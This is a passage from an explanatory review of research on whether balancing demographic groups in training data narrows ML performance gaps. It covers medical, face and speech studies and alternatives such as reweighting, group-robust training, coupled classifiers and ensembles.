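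When researchers changed the group mix by directly selecting intensive-care records, increasing a group's share of the training data generally improved the classifier's AUROC for that group or left it about the same. The classifier performed equally well for younger and older patients at a certain mix, but for ethnicity and sex, it performed better for the same group at every mix.

By contrast, when researchers chose sites, raising the share of one ethnic group or one sex above its share of the test data worsened performance for every group, including that one. The pattern was similar for two methods of choosing sites, so Borza and colleagues attribute the decline to the site-based collection itself. A likely reason is that reaching an unusual group share requires drawing heavily on a few unusual hospitals, whose patients and treatments may differ in other ways. Tan and colleagues had a similar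 problem when they added records from other hospitals.

Borza and colleagues also tried the census income data, varying group shares in steps of five percentage points. For race, age and sex, the mix made little difference unless one group was entirely or almost entirely absent. Gaps in performance remained throughout. They shrank when the researchers used more and deeper decision trees, and overall accuracy often rose too, which suggests that model bias caused part of the gaps.

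Another strategy was to keep adding examples from whichever group the classifier currently performed worse on. This reduced the gap but often selected more people from the majority, because the classifier sometimes performed worse on them. Increasing the minority's share would have been the wrong remedy in those cases.

### The evidence in favour of balancing

A model can make poor predictions for groups missing from its training data. The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, produced widely used formulas for predicting heart disease, but nearly all its original participants were white. Borza and colleagues recount how these formulas gave inaccurate predictions for other racial groups. When researchers used the same risk factors but recalculated their weights from racially diverse data, predictions were about equally good across groups, without a more complicated model.

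Much of the interest in balance for medical images began with *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers varied the proportions of men and women in chest X-ray training sets and found that the mix was strongly linked to the gap in performance. Zhang and colleagues later compared remedies for X-ray classifiers and found that simple balancing was still among the best.

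Idrissi and colleagues (2022) argued more generally, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, that balancing the data could compete with other methods at raising accuracy for the worst-off group. Alloula and colleagues list this paper among several studies in which balancing greatly improved fairness, some using models trained from scratch and others adapting existing ones.

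These findings are compatible with the less encouraging ones. Worst-group accuracy can rise considerably and still be lower than the accuracy for other groups. Balancing also helps more when the original mix leads a model to rely on a misleading clue, as in the experiments on waterbirds and their backgrounds.

#### Men and women in chest X-rays

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the X-ray experiments but used only one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if there was one. Some patients in the public collections had more than 100 X-rays, so using them all could give a few people a large influence on a model. The researchers trained models on sets with no women, half women or only women, and tested each model on equal numbers of both sexes. They did this ten times for each disease in two collections,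 NIH and CheXpert.

If imbalance were the only cause of the gaps, models should do better on the sex they were trained on. Most combinations of disease and dataset did not follow this pattern. In the NIH data, models were better at detecting a collapsed lung in men even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, they were better at detecting it in women. Weng and colleagues point out that Larrazabal and colleagues had also found groups on which models performed poorly even when trained only on that group.

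One proposed explanation for the gap was that breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. A biological cause would also be hard to reconcile with the opposite results in the two collections. When the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images, regardless of the training collection. The test images or their labels therefore seem to be part of the problem.

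A follow-up, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), examined chest drains, tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model can use a drain as an easy clue to the diagnosis, although it is of little use for finding patients who still need treatment. The proportions of patients with drains were:

| Collection and patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
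| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. Among patients with the condition in the NIH data, a larger share of men than women have drains, which would make the condition easier to detect in men. Among patients without the condition in CheXpert, a larger share of men than women have drains, which would cause more false alarms for men. Equal numbers of men and women would leave both differences in place. To remove their effect, a developer would have to balance images with and without drains within each combination of sex and diagnosis, or stop the model from using drains as a clue.

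### Equal numbers of faces

Face recognition systems usually decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a dataset designed for fairness, with about 7,000 people in each of four groups. The dataset calls these groups African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The researchers then removed half the people in one group at a time. The table shows accuracy on a separate set of test images.

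| People in the training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 from each group | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| Caucasian group halved at random | 95.6% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| African group halved at random | 96.1% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| African group halved, most typical faces kept | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| African group halved, least typical faces kept | 96.3% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 90.0% |

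With equal numbers of people from each group, the error for the African group was twice that for the Caucasian group. The Caucasian group had the highest accuracy even with half as many people as each of the others. Removing half of a group lowered its own accuracy by about a point or more, but group size was not the main reason some groups had higher accuracy than others.

Accuracy also depended on which people remained in the training set. Neto and colleagues scored each face by how confidently a classifier assigned it to its labelled group. When they kept only the lowest-scoring half of the African group, accuracy for that group was almost three points lower than when they kept the highest-scoring half, even though both halves had the same number of people.

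The researchers used the scores to build training sets balanced by typicality instead of headcount. With 14,000 people in total, removing people at random while keeping the groups equal in size gave accuracies from 90.0% to 93.8% across the groups. Removing people according to their scores gave accuracies from 91.0% to 92.2%. The average was 91.75% both times. The gap between groups shrank by about two-thirds, partly because accuracy fell by almost two points for the Caucasian group. Both sets gave every group lower accuracy than the full dataset did.

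A typicality score measures how easily a classifier can assign a face to one of the dataset's categories, not the person's ancestry. A low score may mean that the label is wrong. Neto and colleagues repeated the method after correcting labels that differed from the classifier's predictions and still found smaller gaps, so label errors do not fully explain the reduction.

*SynthFaces* (2026) compares a network trained on a balanced set of artificial faces with networks trained on other collections. It measures fairness by dividing the highest error for any racial group by the lowest, at a setting that allows one false match in 1,000. Averaged across five tests, this ratio was 1.10 for the balanced set and 1.53 for Vec2Face, another artificial dataset. However, overall accuracy was lower with the balanced set. The datasets also differed in how their creators generated the faces, so the comparison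 does not isolate the effect of balance.

### Speech recognition and the mix of voices

A study of speech recognition shows how random variation can make one mix look best. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) adapted a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to recordings of audiobooks. They used eleven training sets of 2,671 recordings each, with the share of women rising from 0% to 100%. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

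| Share of women in the training set | Word error rate for women | Word error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The original model made more mistakes on recordings of women than on recordings of men. All eleven training sets reduced this gap, and the set with no women left the smallest one. The error for women was almost identical whether women supplied none of the recordings or half of them. The improvement for women therefore seems to have come mainly from learning the style and sound of audiobooks, which recordings of men could also teach.

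ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that 60% to 70% women offers the best combination of accuracy and fairness, but the evidence for this is weak. Moving from 70% to 80% women raised the error by more than two points for both sexes. That change is larger than the gap between the sexes at any mix, and it is hard to explain by the group mix. The test had only 33 speakers, and the published results include no repeat runs with different samples, so the best share might have been different with another set of recordings. The results do show that equal shares have no special advantage in this dataset.

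The outcome is different when a group's speech is unlike anything in the original data. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) tested Whisper on people with a cleft lip or palate, which can affect how they pronounce many sounds. Adding recordings of such speakers to the training data considerably improved both accuracy and a fairness score for men and women, but a large gap remained. With one of the training mixtures, the word error rate was 36% for women with a cleft and 10% for women without, compared with 23% and 4% for men.

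### Groups that nobody labelled

A developer can balance only the groups that appear in the records. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for other groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, then used a clustering method to sort the images into 15 groups. The method put images together if a general-purpose image model represented them similarly and the heart model gave them similar predictions. It did not use the patients' sex, race, age or diagnosis.

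| Measure | Range across labelled groups | Range across discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Enlarged hearts detected | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The labelled groups included men and women, racial groups, and patients with other conditions. The upper limit for discovered groups is 90% in the paper's abstract but 92% in its results and tables.

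The model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women, but only 10% in one discovered group, which contained disproportionately many men and people with a high body mass index. Equalising the numbers of men and women in the training data would not address the low detection rate in such a group, and an audit by sex would not reveal it. The direction of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices most often distinguished the 15 groups. Sex was mildly associated with five of them.

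Some of the variation arises because the method uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it can put images that the model labels as positive in the same group. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone. About 61% of the patients did have one, so the accuracy was 61%. This was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients. For many of the other groups, the differences in detection may reflect how common the condition was and where the model's cut-off fell more than the model's ability to rank patients by risk.

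When Bissoto and colleagues switched to an image model trained on medical data, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. Four of them were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. With either model, some groups had no clear connection to any recorded characteristic, so a developer who wanted more examples of them would not know whom to recruit.

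## What reduces the gap when equal numbers do not?

The right remedy depends on which part of the error differs between the groups. Adding new features can lower a group's noise floor, collecting more records or averaging several models can reduce estimation variance, and using a more flexible model can reduce model bias. If group B's outcomes depend mainly on something nobody has recorded, 8,000 new records from B will do little to help the employer.

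### Finding which features are missing

Part of what looks like noise may be predictable from facts that the employer does not yet record. If trainees often drop out because childcare falls through, a question about childcare would lower the noise floor. Chen and colleagues propose a way to find where new features would help most. The developer sorts people into clusters, such as occupations or types of illness, and calculates for each one:

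difference in a cluster = | error for A in the cluster − error for B in the cluster |

A large difference suggests that the existing features may describe one group's members in that cluster better than the other's. The developer can then look for features that would tell those people apart.

Chen and colleagues clustered the income data by single features, such as occupation. The table shows how often the model failed to identify people with high incomes.

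| Occupation | High-earning women missed | High-earning men missed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive or managerial (12% of people) | 41.2% | 15.7% |
| All others | 54.3% | 46.1% |

One possible reason is that the label "manager" explains men's salaries better than women's. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing it into finer categories, but they did not test whether this would narrow the gap.

A hospital note can concern several illnesses, so the study of hospital deaths used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each note concerned each of 50 topics. A patient whose note was 30% about heart disease counted as 0.3 of a heart patient. Among heart patients, error rates ranged from about 5% to 20% across ethnic groups.

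Such differences can also come from bias, variance or chance, especially when a search covers 50 topics and five groups. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how useful a feature would be before collecting it widely. The employer could ask 300 trainees about childcare and check whether the answers improve predictions for B before asking every applicant.

### Trying a more flexible model

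Two models that use the same features have the same noise floor. If a more flexible model makes fewer mistakes on group B, the improvement must come from lower bias or variance. Retraining both models on resampled records shows how much of the improvement comes from lower variance. This comparison works even if nobody knows the noise floor.

When the groups follow different labelling rules, a flexible model that includes group membership can learn that a gap in work history predicts completion in A and dropout in B. Separate classifiers for each group can learn this too. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, however, separate classifiers raised the error for both groups because each was trained on fewer records. The researchers also warn that penalties and corrections meant to make a model fairer usually add bias for one group, and they think developers should consider these only after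 reducing the original bias as far as possible.

### Reweighting and group-robust training

A developer who cannot collect more records can change how much the existing ones count. The usual formula for reweighting is:

weight of each record from a group = target share / group share

Rolf and colleagues use the population share as the target. At the employer's new site, where 40% of applicants belong to B, each record from B would get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each record from A a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Training then multiplies each record's loss by its weight and minimises the sum. Averaged over many possible training sets, a classifier's weighted loss equals its loss at the new site.

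Any single training set can give a misleading estimate, though, and heavy weights make this more likely. Suppose the target is equal influence for both groups, and losses vary from person to person by the same amount in each. If σ² is the variance of those losses, the estimated average loss has a variance of:

0.25 × σ² / n_A + 0.25 × σ² / n_B

The next table converts this into the number of evenly divided records that would give an equally precise estimate.

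| Records from A | Records from B | Weight of a B record relative to an A record | Equivalent number of evenly divided records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 99 | 396 |

In the last row, half the training objective depends on 100 people. Replacing one of them affects the objective as much as replacing 99 people from A, so the learned rule can change considerably from one sample to the next.

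Rolf and colleagues prove that the estimated loss of a fixed classifier is most precise when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that group's losses. If B's weight is higher than that, a dataset with more records from B and a lower weight on each would give an estimate with the same expected value and less variance.

Group-robust training, or group distributionally robust optimization, looks for the classifier with the smallest value of:

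largest, over all groups, of (average loss in the group + penalty on model complexity)

Ignoring the penalty, a classifier with an average loss of 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B scores 0.50, the higher of the two losses. One with losses of 0.40 and 0.45 scores 0.45, so the method selects it, even though the average loss across a population that is 90% A rises from 0.32 to 0.41. For logistic regression and similar models, the method gives the same result as reweighting with a particular set of weights, which it determines automatically. This equivalence can fail for neural networks.

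In the 2021 experiments, group-robust training sometimes lowered both the overall error and the worst group's error. This happened on the air-or-land task when animals made up more than 70% of the pictures, and on the skin task when older patients made up less than 20%. Both methods helped less when the group shares were already well chosen.

Group-robust training can also leave avoidable errors in one group when the groups differ in noise. If B's error cannot fall below 12%, a classifier with 12% error for both groups scores as well as one with 5% for A and 12% for B, because the objective counts only the worst group's error.

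### Coupled models

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose a compromise between one shared classifier and two separate ones. Each group has its own classifier, and a penalty keeps the two similar. Training minimises:

loss on A's records using w_A + loss on B's records using w_B + (λ/2) × (‖w_A‖² + ‖w_B‖²) + (γ/2) × ‖w_A − w_B‖²

Here w_A and w_B are the two classifiers' weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights in w. λ controls the penalty on large weights, and γ controls the penalty on differences between w_A and w_B. If γ is zero, the classifiers learn separately. As γ approaches infinity, their weights become identical, although their thresholds can still differ because the penalty does not include them.

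A regression with one feature shows what happens in between. Suppose the feature's average square is 1 in both groups, the loss is half the squared error, and λ is zero. Fitting the groups separately gives a weight of 1 for A's 9,000 records and 2 for B's 1,000.

| γ | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.91 |
| 900 | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| 9,000 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
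| Infinity | 1.10 | 1.10 |

B's weight moves nine times as far as A's because B has a ninth as many records. This helps if B's separate estimate was far from the truth by chance, but hurts if the right weight for B really is 2. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

They compared this method with reweighting in their two-cloud model. The smaller group supplied 10% of the examples and had twice the spread of the larger one. The groups' rules were similar but not identical. For each of several fairness measures, they calculated the mutual information between group and outcome, which is zero when the measure is perfectly satisfied.

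With reweighting, the group weight that was best for one measure was usually not the best for another. Several measures did agree when positive labels had a low weight, but accuracy then fell sharply for both groups. With coupled classifiers, nearly the same value of γ was best for every measure. That value also gave the smallest gap in accuracy, without making the classifier worse for the larger group. The measures came close to their ideal values together but did not all reach them, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

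The pattern was similar on the CelebA photographs. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call these results preliminary and present them only as graphs, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. Their theory covers simple linear classifiers, and they have not yet shown how well coupling works for deep networks.

Coupled classifiers need each person's group label to make a prediction, so they raise the same legal problem as separate ones. They can tolerate some errors in the group labels. In the theoretical model, the fairness measures agreed on the best γ until about a quarter of the examples had the wrong group label.

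### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Claucich and colleagues trained 20 neural networks that had the same design but different random starting points on the same examples, then averaged their predictions. In one test on artificial data, men made up 20% of the examples, and 40% of the women's training labels were wrong. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and reduced the gap between men and women from 1.9 percentage points to almost zero.

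The ensembles also improved accuracy for both sexes on real images. For hair colour, with 80% men in the training set, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, who had started with lower accuracy, and by 0.7 points for women. For chest X-rays, with 60% women, accuracy rose more for women, for whom a single network had been less accurate. The gap was smallest with three networks. With more, the gap grew again, this time in women's favour.

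All 20 networks learned from the same people, so averaging them could remove variation due to the random starting points but not variation due to the sample. Averaging also cannot correct a mistake that most of the networks share, so if most of them wrongly predict dropout for an applicant, the ensemble usually will too.

Ensembles can also widen some gaps. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and group. When the networks judged from a photograph whether a person was at least 40, averaging their predictions raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But the gap between men and women widened by 2.2 points in the rate of positive predictions and by 1.7 points in the true positive rate. A few other gaps narrowed slightly. The paper presents evidence that ensembles help some groups more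 because the individual networks disagree more about them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Claucich and colleagues measured gaps in accuracy, while Schweighofer and colleagues measured gaps in positive predictions and in specific kinds of error. A group can gain accuracy while these other gaps grow. On chest X-rays, which both studies used, Schweighofer and colleagues found almost no change in the gaps between men and women.

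They also tested a correction that sets decision rules for each group after training, such as different cut-offs. This made the predictions fairer and preserved the gain in accuracy. It worked well with ensembles because averaging had made the predicted probabilities more reliable. Like coupled classifiers, though, it requires the developer to treat people differently by group.

### Adding records from other hospitals

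The intensive-care study by Tan and colleagues shows that adding training data from another hospital can have unpredictable effects. Using data from 12 US hospitals, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others from the same hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group.

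Adding almost any extra patient data improved results at some hospitals, but at others it helped little or made results worse. At one hospital, accuracy improved overall and for white patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients and those recorded as "Other", even when the extra data came from that same hospital.

Choosing a hospital with similar patients did not reliably help either. With one type of neural network, accuracy for Black patients improved more when the added data contained more Black patients or resembled the original data more closely, but the researchers did not find this consistently for other groups or types of model.

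Mean discrepancy was a better guide. It is the difference between the rate at which a model predicts a positive outcome for a group and the group's actual rate. If a model predicts death for 5% of a group and 12% die, it must be wrong about at least 7% of the group. Adding records that reduced this discrepancy tended to improve accuracy for minority groups. But discrepancy and accuracy are mathematically linked, and a developer can calculate the discrepancy only after obtaining the new records and retraining the model.

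Tan and colleagues also tried recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match the outcomes of patients kept out of training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the best, median and worst additions.

| Group | Recalibrated? | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
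| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

The paper concludes that recalibration improves the worst outcomes, but its figures show this only for white patients. The worst outcomes for the other two groups became worse. A likely reason is that recalibration used only 200 patients. At the hospitals' average ethnic mix, about 11 of them would be recorded as "Other", too few to have much influence on an adjustment fitted to all 200.

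The best and worst results also exaggerate how much the choice of hospital matters. A test set of 400 would include about 21 "Other" patients, so one changed prediction would move their accuracy by almost five points in a single test. Even if every addition were equally useful, chance would make some look good and others bad. The median changes better show what a typical addition achieves, and without recalibration they were about one point or less.

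Tan and colleagues also conclude that choosing the right data to add matters more than recalibration. However, they compared the best addition without recalibration to the worst addition with recalibration, which favours data selection. A hospital would not know in advance which addition was best.

### When a smaller gap helps nobody

A developer can close a gap by making the classifier worse for the group it serves better. The employer's original classifier is wrong about 8% of A and 14% of B. If the employer reversed the classifier's decisions for a random 7.1% of applicants from A, both groups would have an error rate of 14%, but nobody in B would be better off.

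Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and give four reasons to reject it. Levelling down causes needless harm where accuracy matters for its own sake, as in cancer screening. It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, which can stigmatise them and weaken solidarity. It wastes an opportunity to address long-standing inequalities. It also conflicts with many theories of justice, including those that prioritise the worst-off and those that aim for everyone to have enough.

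The objection does not apply to every loss for the better-served group. In the scaling-law example, moving to equal shares was a trade-off: it raised A's error slightly, which made a much larger cut in B's error possible. Discarding most of A's records narrowed the gap too, but it raised the error for both groups.

Equality can still matter in itself. When places are scarce, for instance, a group's chances depend on how accurately the classifier ranks its members relative to everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider justifications for levelling down but conclude that they rarely hold in practice, and that fair machine learning researchers do not collect the evidence needed to support them.

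They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require a classifier to meet an acceptable standard for every group. For example, the employer could require the classifier to admit at least 95% of the people in each group who would complete the course. The classifier already does this for A but admits only 90% of such people in B. Lowering B's cut-off would raise that figure, and it wouldn't affect anyone in A unless places were limited. It would probably also admit more people who then drop out. Someone would still have to decide what minimum is acceptable, and a gap between the groups could remain even if both met it.

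### The burden of collecting more data

Collecting more records can reduce one group's error without making the classifier worse for another, but recruiting equal numbers requires a larger share of the smaller group to take part. If 90,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B are eligible for a study, recruiting 5,000 from each would involve one in 18 of those in A and half of those in B.

Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can subject a group to undue surveillance or bypass people's consent. They add that more records will not solve the problem if the features or labels misrepresent the group. For example, if managers recorded B's dropouts inaccurately, a larger dataset would repeat those errors.

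Leaving a group out can also harm its members, who may then have to live with a less accurate classifier. In response to the risks, Rolf and colleagues call for data collection that takes account of consent, privacy and power, with numerical targets as only one part of it. They also suggest that developers ask why when the calculated share for a group is far above its population share. A better model or better features may be preferable to more records, but new features can also be intrusive. For example, a question about childcare may improve predictions for B, but applicants may reasonably not want an employer to know the answer.
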